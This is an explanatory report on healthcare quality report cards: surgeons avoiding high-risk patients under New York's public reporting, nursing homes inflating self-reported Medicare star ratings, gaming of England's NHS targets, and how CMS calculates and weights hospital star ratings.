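Surgeons can also game their death rates by avoiding very sick patients. Good risk adjustment ought to make this pointless, since a very sick patient adds a lot to the surgeon's expected deaths. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why a surgeon might do it anyway. The surgeon knows things that the registry doesn't record, such as how advanced a patient's diabetes is. A weak surgeon may do nearly as well as a good one on healthy patients, so avoiding sick ones makes the two harder to tell apart. And a surgeon may fear public disgrace from a run of bad luck more than he values an equally lucky run.

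In a survey of New York heart surgeons by Burack and colleagues (1999), 62 percent said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year, mainly because of public reporting. In a Pennsylvania survey cited by Dranove and colleagues, 63 percent of heart surgeons said they had become more selective, and 59 percent of cardiologists said it was harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Surgeons who disliked the report cards had a reason to exaggerate the harm. We also can't infer much about how many patients went without surgery from surgeons refusing one patient in a year, because another surgeon may have accepted those patients, perhaps one better suited to a difficult case.

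Some of the refused patients may have left the state. *Outmigration for Coronary Bypass Surgery in an Era of Public Dissemination of Clinical Outcomes* (Omoigui et al., 1996) found that the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio received more high-risk patients from New York after the reports began. This seems to contradict Peterson's finding that fewer New Yorkers were leaving for surgery, but both can be true if the sickest patients left while a larger number of healthier ones stayed. However, the Cleveland Clinic was a single hospital, famous for taking difficult cases, so its patients are not enough evidence to draw conclusions about New Yorkers in general.

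Angioplasty gives doctors even more reason for caution. Many patients arrive in the middle of a heart attack, and the sickest are in cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood to keep the other organs working. According to *Assessing Quality in Interventional Practice*, most deaths within 30 days of angioplasty have more to do with the patient's condition than with the procedure. A cardiologist who treats such a patient may therefore be blamed for a death that would have happened anyway, whereas patients who are turned down for the procedure are not counted in the figures. Robeznieks (2005) reported that when Craig Narins and his colleagues surveyed New York's angioplasty doctors, almost 80 percent of respondents agreed that publication had influenced their decisions about high-risk patients.

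In 2006 New York began leaving patients in cardiogenic shock out of its published angioplasty death rates. Doctors could then treat these patients without risking their ratings. But the public can no longer see how hospitals do with the patients in greatest danger, and a hospital can now improve its rate by recording a borderline case as shock.

### Following everyone who had a heart attack

Hannan and Peterson both measured deaths among people who had an operation. If surgeons turn patients away, the death rate in that group can fall while more people die overall. Suppose a model predicts a 3 percent death rate for 1,000 patients, but 900 of them have a 2 percent risk and the other 100 have a 12 percent risk, a difference the model does not capture. If surgeons operate on everyone, 30 patients die. If they recognise the sicker patients and refuse 80 of them, about 20 of the 920 who have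 surgery die, and the death rate falls to 2.2 percent. But if a fifth of the 80 die without the operation, total deaths rise to about 36.

Dranove and colleagues therefore needed a group of patients whom surgeons could not choose. They used elderly people admitted to hospital with a heart attack. An ambulance takes such a patient to hospital regardless of the report cards, and bypass surgery is a common treatment afterwards. In 1994, 16 percent of elderly heart attack patients had it within a year. The researchers used Medicare records of nearly 1.8 million of these patients from 1987 to 1994. They also followed close to a million Medicare patients who had bypass surgery, with or without a heart attack.

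They then measured how much a figure changed in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards arrived, and subtracted the change over the same period in all the other states. This removes the effect of anything that affected the whole country equally, such as better surgical technique. The method works only if nothing else happened to heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania alone, so the researchers repeated their main tests using only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey for comparison. They also repeated them with an allowance for any trend that New York and Pennsylvania already had.

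They judged how ill patients were by how much Medicare had spent on their hospital care in the year before. Surgeons could not alter this by adding diagnoses to a form. The average, after inflation, changed as follows between 1990 and 1994:

| | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% | +8.6% |
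| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% | −1.6% |

Heart attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but bypass patients became markedly healthier only in the states with report cards. After accounting for other differences between hospitals, the researchers estimated the shift at between 4 and 5 percent.

Report cards also appeared to increase the number of bypasses. An elderly heart attack patient's chance of having one within a year, normally about 13 percent, rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points. All of the extra operations went to patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Patients who had been in hospital were sicker. Their bypass rate hardly changed, and their angioplasty rate fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points from a base of 8.8 percent. Both groups waited longer for treatment.

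The healthier patients gained very little from their extra operations, apart from slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. Among the sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by 2.3 percentage points relative to the healthier group, against an average of 9.4 percent, and repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, against an average of 5.5 percent. Their death rate rose significantly in one version of the analysis but not in the other. Hospital spending rose by 3 to 4 percent for the average patient, though this was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used only the three neighbouring states. They concluded that, at least in the short run, the report cards had left patients and society worse off.

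The one benefit was that sicker heart attack patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which are probably better equipped to treat them.

Peterson's favourable result and this unfavourable one conflict less than they seem to, because both teams found that deaths fell among bypass patients. When Dranove and colleagues applied their method only to people who had had a bypass, the death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point. Peterson's figures imply a fall of 0.7 points within 30 days. The teams disagree about the cause. Dranove and colleagues attributed the fall to surgeons operating on healthier people, but Peterson's team had found that New York's bypass patients were becoming riskier. If Peterson's measure of risk depended on recorded diagnoses, fuller recording could explain the disagreement. But Dranove's measure, past hospital spending, is crude too. Most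 heart attack patients had spent nothing on hospital care the year before, and some of them must have been seriously ill.

The full estimate of harm to sicker patients is harder to accept. For every 100 of these patients, there were about 1.5 fewer angioplasties and roughly two more readmissions for heart failure. Even if every missing angioplasty had caused a readmission, that would not account for all of them. Dranove and colleagues suggest that some of the harm came from delays and from a general caution about treating sick patients that their data could not capture. It is also odd that reports on surgeons would discourage angioplasty, which cardiologists perform. Data on who had the operation provide strong, direct evidence that surgeons selected healthier patients, but the evidence that this made so many others ill is weaker.

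Their data also stopped in 1994, at most four years after the first report. Hospitals might have improved later, and surgeons might have become less afraid. According to *The Inverted Circuit*, an article on Canadian health governance, New York's referral patterns took nearly a decade to return to normal, as risk adjustment improved. In a 2026 narrative review, Leivaditis and colleagues still list the avoidance of high-risk patients as a danger of public reporting, but they also report modest gains in some outcomes. The review did not formally assess bias, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

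Dranove and colleagues proposed that states publish results for everyone admitted with a heart attack, instead of everyone who had a particular operation. A doctor who withheld treatment from a dying patient would then still have the death on the record. California and Wisconsin already published results by illness, and the researchers found no robust sign of patient selection there, though they doubted that those reports had much influence. Medicare chose the same approach for the death rates it published from 2007.

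### Who used the report cards

Few patients seem to have changed hospitals. Chassin and colleagues found that hospitals with significantly high death rates treated 8.7 percent of New York's bypass patients in 1989 and 9.5 percent in 1993. The share at hospitals with significantly low rates rose from 15.7 to 17.0 percent over the same period.

Mukamel and colleagues looked more closely at how 13,078 Medicare patients came to have their particular surgeons in 1991 and 1992. Before the reports came out, patients and their doctors already knew something about quality from clues such as a surgeon's hospital and years of experience. The researchers estimated how much of each surgeon's death rate people could have guessed from such clues, and treated the rest as new information. Before publication, that remaining part had no significant effect on a surgeon's odds of being chosen. Afterwards, each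 extra percentage point in it cut those odds by about 6 percent.

Patients' response to the new information depended on how educated their neighbourhoods were. Where education was average or high, black and white patients responded about equally, although white patients had previously had better access to informal knowledge. Patients from the least educated neighbourhoods did not respond. After publication they became more likely to have surgeons whose records already looked poor, perhaps because better-informed patients had filled the good surgeons' schedules.

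Cutler and colleagues found that hospitals the state flagged for high mortality performed about five fewer bypasses a month in the following year, or 10 percent of an average hospital's total. Almost all of the decline was among relatively healthy patients, who had time to compare hospitals. The number of high-risk patients at these hospitals did not fall, which counts against the idea that flagged hospitals protected themselves by turning the sickest away. After the first year, the decline was no longer statistically significant.

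Over a longer period, *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* (Jha and Epstein, 2006) found no link between a good rating and a later gain in market share. The ratings could still have helped patients, because they predicted later performance even though the state took up to three years to publish them. According to MDedge, the adjusted death rate was 1.58 percent for patients of surgeons in the best-rated tenth and 3.20 percent for those in the worst-rated tenth, a difference of about 16 deaths per 1,000 operations.

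Most patients rely on a cardiologist to recommend a surgeon, and cardiologists largely ignored the reports. In a 1990s survey cited by Mukamel and colleagues, 38 percent of New York cardiologists said the information affected their referrals. Newswise's *Study shows cardiac surgeon report cards do not influence referrals* (2013) reports that after 20 years of publication, nearly all cardiologists knew about the surgeons' report cards, but a survey of 317 found that they did not use them when referring patients.

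Surgeons paid more attention to the report cards than patients did. After each report, one in five surgeons in the worst-rated quarter stopped doing bypasses in New York, compared with one in twenty of the rest. These departures could lower the state's death rate even if no patient read a report card. But MDedge reported that of 25 departed surgeons whom Jha and Epstein traced, nine were still doing bypasses in other states, nine had retired and seven had taken jobs that did not involve treating patients. Ten of the 18 who answered questions said that the report card had not influenced their decision. In the Commonwealth Fund's *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings*, Epstein welcomed the departures only if the ratings had identified the right surgeons. If they had not, he said, the result was "extraordinarily disruptive".

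## Nursing home star ratings built on self-reported data

New York's health department audited the data hospitals reported on their heart patients, but Medicare built a much larger rating system, for nursing homes, on self-reported figures that it rarely checked. Medicare had published data on individual homes since the 1990s, but at a hearing in 2007 Senator Ron Wyden asked why it was "easier to shop for washing machines" than to choose a nursing home. CMS responded in 2008 by giving every home between one and five stars. *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) puts the average stay at 835 days, so families have good reason to compare homes before choosing one.

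### How a home earns its stars

CMS rates each home in three areas. The inspection rating comes from state inspectors, who visit about once a year without notice and record violations of federal standards. The staffing rating compares the hours that nurses and aides work with the hours CMS expects, given how ill the residents are. The quality rating combines measures such as the share of long-stay residents who have had a major injury from a fall. Most of these measures come from a standard assessment that the home's own staff fill in for each resident on arrival, every three months and on departure. Until 2018 homes also supplied their own staffing figures, which covered only a short period around the inspection.

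The overall rating starts from the inspection rating. Under the rules that Han and colleagues describe for 2009 to 2013, a home gained a star if it had five stars for staffing, and another if it had five for quality. It lost a star for each of these areas in which it had only one star. An average home, with three stars from inspectors, could therefore reach five through the staffing and quality data it reported itself.

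Extra stars went with higher profits. Han and his co-authors matched the ratings of 1,219 California homes to the homes' financial accounts:

| Stars from inspectors | Highest possible overall rating | Average daily profit per resident if the rating stays the same | Average daily profit per resident at the highest possible rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $8.52 | $9.23 |
| 2 | 4 | $9.23 | $13.25 |
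| 3 | 5 | $10.44 | $16.88 |
| 4 | 5 | $13.25 | $16.88 |
| 5 | 5 | $16.88 | $16.88 |

On these averages, a home with 100 residents would make about $235,000 more a year with five stars than with three. The stars may not have caused all of that difference, since good homes may also attract residents who pay more.

### Rising ratings in California

Between 2009 and 2013, the share of homes with four or five stars for quality rose from about 40 to 60 percent, and the share with four or five stars overall rose from 35 to 55 percent. Inspection ratings did not rise. Although it looks suspicious, this difference proves little because CMS grades inspections on a curve, so those ratings would have stayed flat even if every home had improved. CMS's *Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2026) lists separate cut points for each state.

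*Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018) used better tests, comparing homes' self-reported ratings with what inspectors found. The two should have matched if homes had really improved. Their correlation in the same year was only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation between one year's self-reported ratings and the next year's inspections was slightly negative. But even honest figures would not match inspections closely, because inspectors look at many things besides staffing and falls, and a home with plenty of nurses can have a dirty kitchen.

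Han and colleagues compared the ratings with complaints to California's health department, a measure the homes did not control. Among homes with three stars from inspectors, those that stayed at three overall averaged 4.6 complaints, and those that rose to five averaged 4.1. Homes with five stars both from inspectors and overall averaged 2.4. A family that picked a five-star home could therefore get one with a complaint record much like a three-star home's. But homes that rose from four stars to five had significantly fewer complaints than other homes with four stars from inspectors, so some of the self-reported data did identify better homes.

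To estimate how many homes were inflating their figures, Han and colleagues first picked out a group they presumed honest because the homes had gained no stars from their own data and had relatively few complaints. They used this group to build a model that predicted the highest rating any other home should have, given its size, ownership and similar facts. They labelled 6 to 8.5 percent of the suspect homes as likely inflators because their ratings exceeded the predicted maximum.

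This percentage is much less reliable than the comparison of complaints. The homes presumed honest were by definition ones that had gained no stars, so the model could flag a home that had earned its extra stars through better care. It could also miss a home that exaggerated only a little.

### What payroll records showed

The Affordable Care Act required nursing homes to submit payroll records of who worked each day, and CMS began using them in the ratings in April 2018. KFF Health News' *'Like A Ghost Town'*, an early analysis of records from more than 14,000 homes, found that most homes had fewer nurses and aides than they had reported to the government.

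*Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski, 2019) examined a year of records from 15,399 homes. Seventy percent of homes had reported more staff under the old system than their payrolls showed, according to McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*. Fifty-four percent met CMS's expected staffing less than a fifth of the time, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019). The expected level is a benchmark, and homes could fall below it without breaking the law.

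Part of the gap came from real changes in staffing rather than false reports. The old figures covered the weeks around an inspection, and payroll records show that homes brought in more staff then and cut back after the inspectors left. Industry groups also argued that the payroll system understates hours, because it deducts a 30-minute meal break and can miss overtime by salaried staff. The researchers accepted that the system might miss some salaried work, but replied that four in five nursing home employees are paid by the hour.

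The New York Times later examined staffing on inspection days. For *Maggots, Rape and Yet Five Stars* (Silver-Greenberg and Gebeloff, 2021), the newspaper built a database from millions of payroll records, 373,000 inspection reports and the financial statements of more than 10,000 homes, and obtained unpublished ratings data from academics. *Nursing home data blemishes the ratings*, a version of the story in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, reports that about 70 percent of homes had extra staff on the day inspectors came in 2019, and that the average home added 25 hours of work, or about 8 percent.

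At more than 800 homes, inspection day was the best-staffed day of the year. If inspectors had come on random days, this would have happened at about 40 of the country's 15,000 homes, or about 60 if they came only on weekdays. The Times suggested that many homes knew the date in advance, and a former inspector in Kentucky thought that homes were getting tips. Homes may also have guessed the date, since inspections come about once a year, or called in extra staff when inspectors arrived. In each case, inspectors would see more staff than residents usually have.

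Payroll records are harder to falsify than a home's own estimate, but they can still mislead. Trinity Homes in North Dakota had five stars for staffing, although administrators accounted for half of its nursing hours in 2019. The home said it had ample staff. CMS also uses payroll records to measure how often staff leave, and *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* (2026) found that this measure misses a growing number of short-term workers.

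### Falls that appeared only in hospital bills

When a nursing home resident falls, breaks a hip and goes to hospital, the hospital bills Medicare and the home must record the fall in a discharge assessment. The hospital has no reason to protect the home's rating, so researchers can use its bill to check the home's report.

Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement*, found 150,828 major injury falls in Medicare's hospital bills from 2011 to 2015. They counted a fall only if the resident went to hospital within a day of leaving the home and returned to the same home within a day of leaving hospital, so the staff would almost certainly have known about it. The homes had reported 57.5 percent of these falls.

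The same assessment form also asks about falls in the month before a resident moved in, and homes recorded 94.3 percent of those. Staff had to learn about these falls from relatives or old records, whereas the unreported falls had happened in their own building. Sanghavi and her co-authors suggest that homes may underreport falls they could be blamed for, or may do the admission paperwork more carefully. Some homes also recorded the fall but not the major injury. Staff may not know that a bone is broken until the hospital takes an X-ray, but the researchers found few additional reports when they also searched assessments from after the resident's return.

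The researchers then compared each home's fall rate in the hospital bills with its rate on Medicare's website. The correlation was 0.22, so the published rate accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation between homes. Even perfect reporting would not have produced a correlation of 1, because the published rate leaves out short-stay residents and includes injuries that did not need a hospital stay. Chance also affects the rates, since a single home has few serious falls in a year. But these factors are unlikely to explain such a weak correlation when homes failed to report two falls in five.

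A decade later, little had changed. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), a report by the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG), applied similar methods to the year ending in June 2023. Homes had failed to report 18,369 of 42,236 falls with major injury. For-profit homes did not report 45 percent, nonprofit homes 39 percent and government-owned homes 33 percent. The unreported share ranged from 21 percent in South Dakota to 64 percent in Washington, DC.

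Homes that published fall rates of 2 percent or less had failed to report almost two-thirds of their falls, compared with about one-third at homes that published rates of 5 percent or more. This is partly because leaving out falls lowers a home's published rate, but it still makes a very low rate a poor sign of safety for families using the website. One large New York home with five stars reported three of its 13 serious falls. Its published rate was 1.3 percent, against a national average of 3.4 percent.

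The star ratings count only falls by long-stay residents. Homes failed to report 27 percent of those falls, compared with 54 percent of falls by short-stay residents, so the overall figure of 43 percent overstates the problem for the ratings. The inspector general did not investigate why homes left falls out, so the report does not show whether the omissions were deliberate or careless.

Nursing homes also underreported pressure ulcers, the deep sores that develop when someone lies in one position too long. Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, studied 13,179 homes and found that they had reported 67.7 percent of the severe ulcers that sent long-stay residents to hospital. Homes that reported less than half of their serious falls had slightly better quality ratings, averaging 3.69 stars, than homes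 that reported at least 80 percent, which averaged 3.52. Both groups had nearly the same rate of hospital admissions for falls, but the published fall rate was 2.6 percent for the homes that reported less than half and 3.7 percent for the others, so the homes that reported more fully looked more dangerous.

### Hidden diagnoses and lenient inspections

Homes could also improve a figure by changing which residents it counted. CMS publishes the share of residents who take antipsychotic drugs, because homes sometimes use the drugs to keep people quiet. The figure leaves out residents with schizophrenia, who may need the drugs. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A Flawed Nursing Home Rating System*, the Times found that the share of residents diagnosed with schizophrenia had risen 70 percent in a decade, to one in nine, compared with about one in 150 people in the general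 population. Homes may have admitted more people with mental illness over those years, but falsely diagnosing a resident who takes the drugs lowers the published figure, much as upcoding lowers a surgeon's adjusted death rate.

The inspection part of the rating, which homes do not report themselves, also failed to reflect serious problems. Inspectors had found at least one problem involving potential abuse within three years at nearly 1,200 five-star homes, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports. In 2019 inspectors concluded that an employee of a San Diego home had raped a resident, but they classified the violation as causing potential rather than actual harm, and the home kept its five stars. In December 2021 the Times reported that at least 2,700 dangerous incidents had not counted towards the ratings, according to Health Justice Monitor's *Failure of Nursing Home Safety Monitoring*. Homes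 could appeal against inspectors' findings in secret, and some findings stayed off the website even after the homes lost their appeals.

### Choices and care

The stars influenced where people went. After CMS introduced them, the market share of one-star homes fell by 8 percent and that of five-star homes rose by more than 6 percent, according to research by Werner and others that Han and colleagues cite. Families probably gained if they left a one-star home for one that inspectors had given five stars, but may not have if they chose a home that had inflated its own figures.

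It is harder to tell whether care improved. The quality ratings rose, but homes supplied most of the data behind them. The switch to payroll records also makes staffing before and after 2018 difficult to compare.

Poorer residents probably gained less. Many rely on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, which often pays homes less than other payers do. *Medicaid payment rates and nursing home staffing levels across ownership types* (2026) found that homes in the lowest band of Medicaid payments provided 3.43 hours of nursing care per resident per day, about 45 minutes less than the 4.19 hours in the highest band. A bad rating may embarrass the managers of a poorly paid home, but it does not give them money to hire nurses. Grabowski told McKnight's that homes with many Medicaid residents may be unable to offer the higher wages that would attract weekend staff.

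Poorer families may also have worse information. In Sanghavi and Chen's data, people with both Medicare and Medicaid made up 57 percent of residents at the homes that reported the fewest falls, and 52 percent at those that reported the most. But the pattern for pressure ulcers ran slightly the other way. None of this evidence tracks where poorer people went after the ratings appeared, so it cannot measure how much less they gained from them.

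### Whether more stars mean better care

Ratings that contain false figures can still rank most homes in roughly the right order. Williams, Zheng and White (2019), in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, found that homes with better inspection and quality ratings had more staff according to payroll records, which are separate from the homes' own quality reports. Using hospital bills, the inspector general also found more serious falls in homes with fewer stars, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *OIG Reports Examine Trends in Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*.

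Earlier data on falls are less favourable. Sanghavi and colleagues found that in 2014 the correlation between a home's overall stars and its rate of falls recorded in hospital bills was 0.05, so the stars were almost no guide to which homes had high rates of serious falls. The later result may differ because the ratings had improved with the addition of payroll records and some measures based on bills. Five-star homes could also have fewer falls on average even if the stars remain a poor guide to any particular home. Falls are an imperfect test, because a home that encourages frail people to walk may have more falls and fewer pressure ulcers.

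The star ratings also did little to predict how safe residents would be from Covid-19. More than 130,000 nursing home residents had died of it by March 2021, and the Times found that residents of five-star homes were about as likely to die of it as residents of one-star homes. UCLA Anderson Review's *Medicare Ratings Didn't Predict Nursing Homes' Initial COVID-19 Vulnerability* reports that academic researchers found no fewer or smaller outbreaks at higher-rated homes in the first wave. The level of infection in the surrounding community mattered more. A well-run home in a badly infected city could easily have an outbreak, so these findings are weak evidence about how well the stars predict ordinary care. They do show that families were mistaken if they took five stars as a promise of safety in an emergency.

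The defence of the star ratings is strongest for the extremes and for the parts based on data that homes do not report themselves. A one-star inspection rating is a reason to worry, but a low fall rate may only mean that staff did not record the falls. CMS's *Five-Star Quality Rating System* advises families to visit a home and consult local advocates as well as check its stars.

### The rules in 2026

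The ratings still combine inspections, staffing and quality measures, but CMS relies less on unverified reports from homes than it did in 2008. Staffing figures now come from payroll records. In January 2023 CMS announced that it would audit schizophrenia diagnoses and lower the quality ratings of homes that had recorded them wrongly. It also said it would post inspection findings that homes were disputing.

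In January 2026 CMS began checking antipsychotic use against insurance records as well as homes' assessments, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Posts Updates to the Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System*, a notice from the industry's main trade association. A home can no longer hide a prescription just by leaving it off the form. But CMS still excludes residents with a history of schizophrenia, so a false diagnosis can still improve a home's figure unless an auditor catches it. In April CMS corrected the calculation because it had failed to exclude some of these residents, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User's Guide*.

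In July 2026 CMS raised the score needed for each quality star rating by half of the average improvement in homes' scores since January 2025, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Updates Five-Star Technical User's Guide for July 2026 Refresh*. If the average score had risen by 40 points, for example, each threshold would go up by 20. This slows the drift towards four and five stars. However, if some of the improvement comes from inflated reports, an honest home whose score has not changed could lose a star because other homes exaggerated theirs.

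The falls measure is changing more slowly. According to HHS OIG, in September 2025 CMS was still developing a version that would add hospital bills to homes' own reports, and had not yet published the specifications. CMS has also begun auditing a sample of homes' medical records, starting with the measures that affect what Medicare pays the homes. It accepted HHS OIG's recommendations to make the falls data complete and to consider similar fixes for other measures, but HHS OIG still lists both as unimplemented, with the next update due in January 2027.

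## Hospital star ratings and the cost of reporting

England began giving stars to hospitals in 2001, seven years before Medicare gave them to nursing homes. The ratings covered trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and ambulance services in the National Health Service (NHS). *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how the government condensed about 50 targets and indicators into a single score of zero to three stars. A few "key targets", mostly for waiting times, counted most. An ambulance service that reached fewer than 65 percent of its most urgent calls within eight minutes could get zero stars for that reason alone.

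Managers had good reason to care about the ratings. In the first year, 12 hospitals got no stars, the health secretary called them the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Bevan and Hamblin report that nurses at one zero-rated hospital asked for changing rooms because people were accosting them in the street when they were in uniform.

### Shorter waits and ways round the targets

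The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004, although more people were coming. In March 2003, almost nobody on the waiting list for a planned hospital admission in England had been waiting more than a year. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, where governments did not publish rankings, the shares were 10, 16 and 22 percent.

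Patient surveys suggest that the improvement was real but smaller than the official figures implied. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in an emergency department rose from 69 percent in 2002/03 to 77 percent in 2004/05, when the official figure was 96 percent. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but that would not easily explain a 19-point gap.

Ambulance services improved most on what the government measured. The number of services that reached 75 percent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes rose from three of 32 in 2000/01 to 26 of 31 in 2004/05. The ratings had no eight-minute target for less urgent calls, and in each of those years only one service reached 75 percent of them in that time.

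Some of the recorded times were false. If staff record times honestly, the number of responses should fall gradually after seven minutes, with no sudden change at eight. In about a third of ambulance trusts, inspectors found an abrupt drop just after eight minutes, and in some a spike just before it. They used the number of calls at each point between seven and eight minutes to predict how many should have taken between eight and nine. In most of the suspicious cases, the actual number differed from the prediction by more than chance would explain, which implied that staff had changed times of just over eight minutes to just under. The inspectors estimated that these changes improved a trust's result by at most 6 percent. Some trusts had improved by up to 20 percent, so false times cannot account for most of the gain.

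A more serious doubt concerns which calls counted. Each trust decided which emergencies might be immediately life-threatening, and the share of calls they put in this category ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues classified calls according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, but inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. In 2006 an audit found that six of the 31 trusts had recorded response times inaccurately, and that some had changed a call's urgency after the ambulance arrived.

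The eight-minute limit was also a crude guide to saving lives. About 6 percent of Scottish cardiac arrest patients whom ambulances reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. Researchers estimated that 8 percent would have survived if ambulances had arrived within eight minutes, and 10 percent if they had arrived within five. But a service got no more credit for arriving in five minutes than in eight.

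Hospitals found other ways to meet their targets. Bevan and Hood describe emergency departments that brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waits. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, and those ambulances could not answer other calls. One major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 of its patients lost their sight as a result, even though its waiting-time figures could have been accurate.

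Nobody knows how common such practices were, because the government did not systematically audit the figures. Spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood suspected that ministers had little desire to look more closely at results that made them look good. They proposed independent audits, more in-person visits, and making it less predictable when and how the government would measure performance. They did not want to scrap targets, because the alternatives had also failed.

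A good rating was also weak evidence of good medical treatment. *Hospitals' star ratings and clinical outcomes*, which Bevan and Hood cite, found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care.

### League tables return

England abolished the star ratings after 2005. In September 2025 the government began publishing quarterly league tables of trusts, with separate tables for acute hospitals, ambulance services, and mental health and community services. According to NHS Providers, which represents trusts, the government wanted to end what ministers called rewards for failure and to give patients more choice.

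According to NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework*, the overall table ranks each trust by its average score across many measures. Other tables, meant mainly for patients, rank trusts on one measure, such as waits for planned treatment. Officials also put each trust into one of four segments. They cannot place a trust in financial deficit higher than the third, according to Healthcare Management's *Leagues tables mark 'new era of transparency and accountability', claims DHSC*. This rule may push managers to control spending, but a patient could mistake a budget problem for bad care. Moorfields, which came top of the first acute table, is a specialist eye hospital whose work is very different from that of a general hospital with a busy emergency department.

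Early assessments are cautious. After both the second and third releases, NHS England warned that it did not yet know how much scores normally vary between quarters. It had reported limited change in overall national performance after the second. The NHS Confederation (2025), which represents health service organisations, supported openness but said that the tables could give a partial or even misleading view. These assessments do not measure the tables' effect on care. When NHS England published the tables for April to June in September 2026, the series was only a year old, too short to separate a response to the rankings from seasonal changes and existing trends.

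### How Medicare calculates a hospital's stars

In the United States, Medicare has given hospitals an overall rating of one to five stars since 2016. CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026) describes the current method, which combines 52 measures, including death rates, infections, return visits to hospital and patients' opinions of the nurses.

CMS first puts the measures on a common scale. It takes a hospital's distance from the average and divides it by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely hospitals differ. It reverses the sign where a low figure is good, so that a positive score always means better than average. It then averages the scores within each of five groups and combines the groups:

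summary score = 0.22 × (mortality + safety + readmission + patient experience) + 0.12 × timely and effective care

To get a star rating, a hospital needs at least three measures in each of at least three groups, one of which must be mortality or safety. If it has no score for a group, CMS divides that group's weight among the others in proportion to their weights. For a hospital with no safety score, for example, mortality would count for about 28 percent instead of 22.

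CMS next places each hospital in a peer group with others that have enough measures in the same number of measure groups. An algorithm then sorts each peer group's summary scores into five clusters of similar scores. The highest cluster gets five stars and the lowest gets one. A hospital's stars therefore depend on its peers' results as well as its own. In 2026, 385 of the 3,203 rated hospitals got five stars and 204 got one.

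Under this system a hospital could do badly on safety and still earn five stars. In 2026 CMS added a rule that limits a hospital to four stars if it is in the worst quarter for safety and has scores on at least three safety measures. The limit affected only 15 hospitals. CMS does not mark them on its website, so a patient cannot tell which four-star hospitals would otherwise have had five. From 2027, hospitals in the worst quarter will lose a star unless they would otherwise have only one, which will probably affect several hundred hospitals.

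Many smaller hospitals will be exempt from both rules. CMS's figures imply that 844 of the rated hospitals, or about a quarter, have fewer than three safety measures. Penalising a hospital on one or two figures that chance could easily distort would be unfair, but the absence of a penalty at such a hospital is not evidence that it is safe.

### When the weights change

CMS previously used a statistical model to set the weights within each group. The model assumed that one hidden factor, such as safety, lay behind all the measures in a group, and gave more weight to measures that tended to rise and fall together. This avoided arguments among experts about which measures mattered most, but a small change in the data could produce very different weights.

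In 2018 Rush University Medical Center in Chicago received advance notice that it would drop from five stars to three, although its results had improved in many areas. Chicago Booth's *A Problem with Hospital Ratings* attributes the drop to a change in how the rating model weighted its safety measures. The model had given most weight to a combined measure of several kinds of harm, including falls and infections, but now gave most weight to complications after hip and knee replacements, which affect far fewer patients. According to McKnight's, Rush calculated that a single measure made up about 98 percent of the safety score both before and after the change.

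Rush took its analysis to CMS in May 2018, and CMS postponed the ratings due in July. CMS published them the following February, after changing the method so that the combined measure dominated again, and Rush received four stars. Changes in the weights had moved a hospital between star levels without making any patient safer or less safe. But Rush's data had also changed since its five-star rating, so it is unclear exactly how much of the original fall was due to the weights. Dan Adelman of the University of Chicago's business school compared the system to a teacher who decides after the exams how much each one counts.

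In 2021 CMS replaced the model with the simple averages it uses now, according to the AAMC, the association of American medical schools and teaching hospitals. The weights no longer shift with small changes in the data, but somebody still has to choose them. Two invented hospitals show why this matters:

| | Elm | Oak |
|---|---|---|
| Score in each of the four groups with a 22 percent weight | 0.30 | 0.10 |
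| Score for timely and effective care | −0.60 | 0.50 |
| Summary score with CMS's weights | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Summary score with equal weights | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Elm scores higher under CMS's weights, and Oak scores higher under equal weights. A patient who fears complications might reasonably prefer Elm, while one who worries about long emergency room waits might prefer Oak.

Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2022), in *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings Using the Current Technical Specification*, ran this test on 3,339 real hospitals, giving all five groups equal weight and leaving the data unchanged. The average hospital moved only 2.6 places on a scale of 100, but 24.5 percent of hospitals changed stars. Nearly all of these gained a star, which suggests that the boundaries between clusters moved more than the hospitals did.

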